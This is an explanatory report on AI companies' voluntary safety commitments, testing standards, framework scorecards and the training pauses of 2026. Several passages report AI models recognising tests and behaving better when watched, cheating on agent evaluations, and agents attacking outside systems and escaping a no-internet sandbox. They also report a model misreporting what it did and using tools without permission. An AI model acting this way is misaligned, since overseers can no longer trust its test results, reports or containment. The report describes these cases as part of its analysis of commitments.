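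NIST has started on the harder kinds of test. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with existing tools such as a web search. This is closer than any benchmark to what the public wants to know, but it needs human volunteers and takes much longer. Two weeks earlier, NIST had proposed a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with comments open until 18 December.

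NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, helps organisations design assessments to suit their own needs rather than to produce comparable results. That is useful to a hospital choosing software, but two hospitals that follow it carefully could end up with completely different tests.

ISO and IEC are writing the only formal standard discussed here that is specifically about red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. They published an overview of testing, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), in November 2025. Work on Part 7 began in April 2025 and is still at an early stage. If it takes the usual three years or so, the standard will appear in 2028. It will cover definitions, risks, and how to plan and carry out an assessment on any kind of AI system. Guidance that broad is unlikely to specify details such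 as how many times to ask a chatbot about nerve agents. A separate part on systems that generate text, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, may be more specific, and a working group has prepared a draft.

The AILuminate benchmark, published by the engineering body MLCommons in December 2024, tests every model with the same prompts in twelve categories of hazard. It uses the same automatic graders and gives each model one of five grades, from poor to excellent. This makes the results much easier to compare than two companies' own reports. But the original version sends each prompt only once, so it doesn't show how a model would hold up against someone who keeps trying.

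Results from red-teaming competitions are easier to compare. CAISI and UK AISI worked with the security company Gray Swan and several developers to study a large public competition to attack AI agents, described in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. If organisers give every model the same attackers, rules and time, they remove several of the differences between company reports. Competitions are less suitable for the most serious dangers, because few companies would want the public trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon from a model without safeguards.

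A common format for results can also help, but it can't fix the underlying tests. By June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) had gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models into one system. A reader can quickly look up two scores there but still has to check whether the testers measured the same thing.

### Two problems that a written standard does not remove

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the text that developers use to train their models. A model trained on the questions may do better on them than on new ones of the same difficulty. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of refusals, it can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests but not similar ones. The second error is worse for the public, and a company has less reason to look for it.

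The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that does this (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

Secret questions, however, make a test harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether it tested a model's memory for facts or its ability to plan. They recommend publishing one example question with the sensitive details removed. Secret questions also don't stay secret forever, because testing a closed model means sending them to the developer's computers. A standard can require fresh questions, but someone then has to keep writing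 them and show that each new set is as hard as the last.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone at the company intending it.

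Models can often recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and in the same year OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models were less likely to break rules secretly when their written reasoning showed that they knew they were being tested.

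A model can also cheat to get a higher score, for example by finding the answers online instead of working them out. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes CAISI's published account of how models cheat in tests of agents, which includes lessons on using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while behaving well only for the test makes it look safer than it is, so testers can't correct for both by adding a single safety margin.

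A standard could require realistic tests and a search of the transcripts for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These steps would help, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Two companies could then follow the same procedure and get the same score even though one company's model behaves well and the other's is just better at spotting tests.

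## Have companies done what they said they would?

The largest developers have mostly kept their promises to publish, though some papers were late. A few other signatories have never published what they promised. There is much less public evidence about whether companies have kept promises about internal practices, such as guarding model weights.

### Scores for the White House commitments

The most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen signatories. They used only material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

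The commitment on model weights became three indicators. Its text asks companies to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff who need it for their jobs. OpenAI and Microsoft both described a secure research environment and controls on access, but neither documented an insider-threat programme, so each scored two out of three, or 67%. Anthropic also scored 67%, because it described an insider-risk programme but not limits on which staff could reach the weights. Amazon and Google earned one point each. The other 11 companies earned none, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9% instead. The difference comes down to Palantir, which has full marks in a table in Wang and colleagues' preprint but appears in the text among the companies with zero.)

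The companies' average score across all 30 indicators was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in the preprint. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

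Some of this spread reflects differences in the companies' businesses. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate either and so had nothing to label. Companies that mostly don't develop models could lose points on the promise to protect model weights if they didn't describe their security, even though they had few weights to protect.

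Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. It seems unlikely that sixteen companies made no effort to explain AI to the public, so that result may mostly show how hard the promise is to interpret.

### What the scores cannot show

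Under this method, a company with excellent but undisclosed security gets the same zero as a company with none. That is a little harsh, since only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. The 17% is decent evidence that companies explain their security badly, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could steal the weights.

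The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers didn't accept every claim. Meta got no credit for information sharing when it cited published material about its models, because sharing had to go beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

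The researchers also had to use their own judgement when promises were vague. In the commitment on societal risks, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, among other things. The researchers counted this as met if a company identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. Two researchers scored every case separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480, far fewer than the roughly half expected from random guessing. Still, a difference of a few points between two companies doesn't mean much.

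The total also depends on how much each commitment counts. Public reporting has seven indicators and bug bounties have two, so publishing a thorough report on a model can raise a company's score far more than paying outsiders to find flaws. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average in the preprint's table would be 49%.

Finally, a point doesn't show that a company did anything new. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better fit how the first group already worked. They recommend that, six months after making a promise, signatories publish a report on what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments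 and what it has done about each, which is useful even to a reader who disagrees with the company's assessment.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to judge, because the promised safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The table shows how the sixteen original signatories did.

| What the company published | Companies |
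|---|---|
| A framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft by the deadline, and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework that trackers could find | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

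The last two rows are based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what signatories had published. Of the four companies that joined just before the summit, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, while MiniMax and 01.AI had not when METR compiled the list. All four signed only days before the deadline, so it is fairer to judge them by what they did afterwards.

Some companies published on time but left out part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. At most six companies can have passed, so the group must have considered at least three of the nine frameworks published on time incomplete.

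Some of the missing frameworks are now very late. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework, more than two years after signing. Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have an unpublished framework, but it promised at Seoul to publish one.

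### Late and missing documents

Companies have also released models before publishing the safety documents that were supposed to accompany them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's test results and limitations. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

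Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and well before it declared the model generally available. Google still called the model "experimental", though by then anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Outside experts found little detail in the first version of the card and noted that it didn't mention Google's own safety framework. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked its models.

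Whether Google broke a promise depends on how strictly one reads the White House commitments, which require reports on significant new models but set no deadline. A model card published three weeks after release meets the wording, but it doesn't help someone deciding in the first week whether to rely on the model.

The xAI case is harder to excuse. On 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline, the company published a draft framework that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May without public explanation and published the final framework in August.

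In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the February draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

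OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This explanation fits the July 2023 commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Because a company usually decides which of its models count as "frontier", it can keep every promise it made about frontier models and still release a widely used model with little safety information.

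### How reviewers graded the frameworks

The simplest test of a framework's contents is whether they include the promise companies made in Seoul to stop when they can't keep a model's risks below their own thresholds. By December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both. Cohere had neither. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia also lacked the kind of capability threshold METR was looking for.

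These counts show only whether a framework mentions a topic. Stelling and colleagues, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, tried to grade how well each framework covers it. They scored the same twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment earned a higher score than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

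Some of the weakest scores were for defining risk tolerance, meaning how much harm a company would accept and how likely that harm could be. No company reached 25%. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, which makes it difficult to show that a company broke its word.

Part of the gap looks easy to close. Stelling and colleagues combined the best scores that any company had earned on each criterion and got 54%, three times the median. The biggest gap was in governance, which includes audits and rules about who can stop a release. Companies can borrow those arrangements from other industries without waiting for better science.

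The researchers scored companies against a benchmark they describe as aspirational, so an 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promise. Nobody at Seoul promised to manage AI the way nuclear power stations are managed. The researchers also graded whether a process existed on paper, not how good it was, so a company could score well on thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

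The Midas Project graded slightly more generously, but its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it failed six companies. It said the thresholds were vague even at companies with detailed published frameworks, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Two broader scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, including the training data, capabilities and effects on society. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

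Companies' average transparency score was 41 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, according to the project web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers had added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, so the figures alone can't show how much of the drop came from companies disclosing less. The 2025 average was still four points above the 2023 average. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, which shows that a high score was possible under the stricter criteria. The researchers concluded in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry.

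The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. It covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The institute sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

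Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, from December 2025, Meta's grade has risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. OpenAI scored 2.28, two hundredths of a point short of another C+, and one passage in the index still lists its grade as a C+. The institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use since December, so the two editions don't measure exactly the same things.

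In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers complained of a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took a later edition of the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The reviewers' main evidence was that four leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause.

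### Where the scorecards agree and where they clash

| Company | White House commitments, from Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, from Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | No framework to grade | Not graded |
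| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework to grade | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three columns. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the graders mostly read the same public documents. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own reviewers set the grades. If a company's documents describe its work too favourably, all three scorecards could overrate it.

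The scorecards disagree mostly because they measure different things. IBM is the most transparent company in the Stanford index, but it gets a middling score on the White House commitments and never published the framework it promised at Seoul. A company that documents its models carefully but has written little about catastrophic risks could get all three results. Meta beats Google by one point on frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google 20% and Meta 5% for their safety work overall. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on some points, while AI Lab Watch also counted things like safety research. Meta's lead is in any case too small to matter when the scoring involves this much judgement.

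A company's score can depend heavily on the criteria used. In 2023, fifteen academics and other specialists compared companies' policies with the British government's list of good practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* reports that the best company met 82% of them. Two years later, the best company met 34% of SaferAI's criteria. The score was lower because SaferAI's criteria were much more demanding, not because safety policies had become that much worse.

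Whether Mistral published a framework and when Gemini's model card came out are matters of fact, but whether Google "empowered" its safety team depends on how one interprets a promise Google made. Many of the other judgements rest on what the graders think a responsible company should do. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, a subject it says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. It also counts whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A low grade doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise, even if these are excellent things to ask of it. For example, Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for their safety frameworks, but only Mistral had signed a promise at Seoul to publish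 one.

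## What happens when keeping a promise is costly?

A company can score well on promises that are easy to keep. Suppose half of all developers are committed enough to keep a safety promise even when it requires a large sacrifice, and the rest would keep it only when doing so is easy. Both kinds will publish a model card that takes a few days to write, so the card doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. Now suppose a promise requires a company to delay a launch, and 80% of the committed developers do so, against 20% of the others. When an outsider sees a developer delay, the chance that it is one of the committed ones rises from 50% to 80%.

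A company's decision to hold back a product isn't conclusive evidence that its promise constrained it. An incident may have frightened its executives, customers may not want the product, or the company may expect a law. The public also hears mostly about delays that companies choose to announce, and much less about launches that went ahead over staff objections.

A company can also rewrite a promise that is expensive to keep. The Seoul commitments allow this if the company tells the public and gives reasons, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done it.

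### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its first safety framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. But it adds a section on what happens if a rival releases such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI could then lower its own safeguards in that area, after rigorously confirming what the rival had done, if it:

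- judged that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledged the change;
- kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shared information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its own caution can do less good when a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which OpenAI's announcement had condensed to a statement that the company "may adjust our requirements".

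The conditions are better than the short version suggests, but they still let the least careful developer set the safety level for everyone else. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have very few and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. Suppose a rival's release creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.1 percentage points. That increase might not seem meaningful, but if five developers reason this way, together they add half as much risk as the rival did.

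The clause does at least give people advance warning. Without it, a company under the same pressure might weaken its safeguards without telling anyone.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards to match a model's capabilities. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Later versions changed both the promise and its exceptions.

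| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause; loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause, but possibly lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but its security no longer had to stop some insiders with access to systems that process model weights |
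| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause; a narrower undertaking to delay if Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant |

Version 3.0 made by far the largest change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy named the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and backed them with the commitment to pause. The new text instead separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for the company's safety work, and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps that structure, including an appendix on competitors.

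Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had also concluded that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers setting ambitious goals.

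The most serious form of the argument from competition is that a careful developer that stops altogether leaves less careful ones to build the most capable models. A promise that leads to this result may not be worth keeping.

However, Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. It could have promised then to pause only if its rivals did the same, and people deciding whether to work for the company or regulate it would have known how far they could rely on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its word. It probably didn't break the letter of its promise, because it had always said the policy would change. But if a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it would hurt its business, the promise gives outsiders little protection in the situation it was made for.

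### Telling learning from retreat

A safety framework, like a formal standard, has to change as new dangers appear. Anthropic (2026) says it learned a great deal about its policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years. OpenAI also made a useful revision in 2025. It split its broad "model autonomy" category into several parts and gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds, because it considered this a distinct risk and had separate tests for it.

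An outsider trying to tell learning from retreat can start with the reason a company gives for changing its policy. If a test turned out to measure the wrong thing, or a safeguard worked better than expected, the company has learned something about the danger. A rival's behaviour may be a good reason to change a policy, but it doesn't make the company's own model any safer. By this measure, Anthropic's removal of the duty to pause was mostly a retreat, though perhaps a defensible one. Its new risk reports and outside review look more like learning, since they require more of the company than before.

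The timing of a change is also informative. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Stopping a trusted employee from stealing model weights is very hard, so the old wording may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had said so a year earlier, when no model needed the protection.

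Some changes don't clearly fit either group. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion, which includes political manipulation, out of its framework and into its ordinary usage rules. It said the framework was for severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Test results alone can't show whether this decision about which harms to worry about was right.

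Developers could make these judgements much easier by applying both the old and new versions of a revised framework to their next model and publishing both results. If the old version would have required a pause and the new one permits a launch, everyone could see that the revision made the launch possible. This would take little extra work, because the company would already have most of the test results. xAI's framework would compare badly, since the company dropped the draft thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded.

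### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

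Anthropic gave up sales by not offering its best model to the public. This was real restraint, but according to the model's system card (a longer form of model card), no promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required it.

Commercial motives may have contributed to the company's decision to limit access. The announcement was excellent publicity among companies that buy security tools, and large models are expensive to run, so a developer short of computing capacity gives up less by limiting access. The restraint was also fairly brief. By 12 June the company was offering newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

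### OpenAI pauses training twice

OpenAI's framework contains a clear promise to stop development. If a model reaches "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

In late July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the attack and the evidence about Astra.

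The order of events suggests that the attack led to the pause. The promise may help explain why OpenAI then kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training exercises and evaluations continued. OpenAI had found only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the threshold, so the promise to halt may not have applied yet.

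The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI. The Chinese report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes investors disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would increase the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

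Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases, but that he still expected new models soon. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The delay to that model was therefore short, and its cost is hard to estimate without knowing the original launch date.

Some online commenters suspected marketing, or thought other labs might cite safety to explain training runs that went badly. As 刘 notes, people outside OpenAI can hardly tell a pause for safety from a pause for technical trouble. The incident makes the official explanation more believable, since few companies would invent an attack by their own agents to hide a disappointing training run, but it doesn't show whether the repairs were good enough.

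On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. One of its safety leads said the company had also stopped running them, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. Stopping use of the models as well is stricter than only pausing training, because staff can't use them for research in the meantime. The pause was short. OpenAI announced it on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

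Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The exercise also exposed a weakness in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, so people outside the company benefited. But OpenAI decided when the work was finished. Reuters also reported that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

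Expected regulation is a weaker explanation for the September pause, at least regulation from the White House. Lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down, but OpenAI was being more cautious than the president wanted. Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

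### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due out in October. It was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release for safety reasons.

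The model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

This is better evidence of restraint than either pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and had an approximate launch date. It is less clear whether a promise was the reason. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The framework mentions low levels of deception as one possible way to argue that a model is safe, but it sets no minimum honesty score that GPT-6.1 Astra could have failed to meet.

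A simpler explanation is that business customers don't want an agent working on their files if it misreports its actions or uses services without permission. OpenAI might therefore have shelved the model even if it had never made a safety promise. Another incident would also have been more embarrassing after those of the summer, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House.

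The financial loss was probably limited too. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI gave up an improvement rather than a whole product. By mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

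A rough calculation shows what such a delay might cost. According to 刘, Anthropic told investors it was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. If the next model would raise that rate by a tenth (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late would cost about $750 million. The true cost could be much lower if Anthropic makes up the time, or higher if customers move to a rival and stay there.

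Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic had removed its general duty to pause nine months earlier. The White House accord may have played some part, since Anthropic had promised in it to strengthen its internal controls and would have needed to do some of this work anyway. But the accord did not require Anthropic to stop training in the meantime. This case is the hardest of these to explain by outside pressure.

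The training delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Such a small figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' training continue. But the estimate measures only time, and the delay could be worth far more than three days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let someone steal the model.

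Anthropic weakened its written promise in February 2026, then held back a model in April and a training run in November, though its policy apparently required neither. Critics who expected the company to race ahead without the promise were wrong, at least in these cases. But its conduct is also awkward for its defenders, because if restraint depends on the judgement of a company's current leaders and not on its published policy, outsiders can't predict when it will happen or how long it will last.

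### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, it refused to give up two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was in use on classified military networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses.

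Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, especially since a commander might discover the limit during a crisis. In their view, elected officials and the courts should decide what the military may do.

Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy data on people's movements and web browsing, and a model could assemble millions of these records into detailed profiles. "All lawful uses" would therefore permit surveillance close to the kind the Pentagon said it didn't want.

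Anthropic let Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's 27 February deadline pass. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction suspending much of this, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

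Anthropic kept a limit that a government was pressing it to abandon, at a potentially enormous cost. The refusal had some commercial benefits, since Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on this to make up for losing government business, so the dispute is strong evidence that its leaders meant what they said about these two uses.

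Anthropic's willingness to risk its business shows that a company may keep a costly promise, but it is much weaker evidence that voluntary limits protect the public. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract contained similar protections, while critics doubted that wording tied to existing law would add much to that law. Either way, the Pentagon could look for a supplier whose terms it preferred. If Congress had banned the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, the Pentagon could not have avoided the ban by changing suppliers, and Anthropic would not have had to risk its business to defend the limits.

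## Have the promises made AI systems safer?

Some AI systems have become much harder to misuse since 2023, partly because of work by government testers to whom companies voluntarily gave access. It is much less clear that the promises caused the improvement. And in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had all signed the White House and Seoul commitments, disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

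### From a promise to a harm avoided

A promise makes people safer only if it leads a company to do something it would not have done otherwise. That work must also change the company's models or the controls around them, and the change must prevent some harm.

There is plenty of evidence that companies do what they promised, but little that the promises are the reason. Wang and colleagues recommended progress reports partly to clarify whether signing had changed what the companies did.

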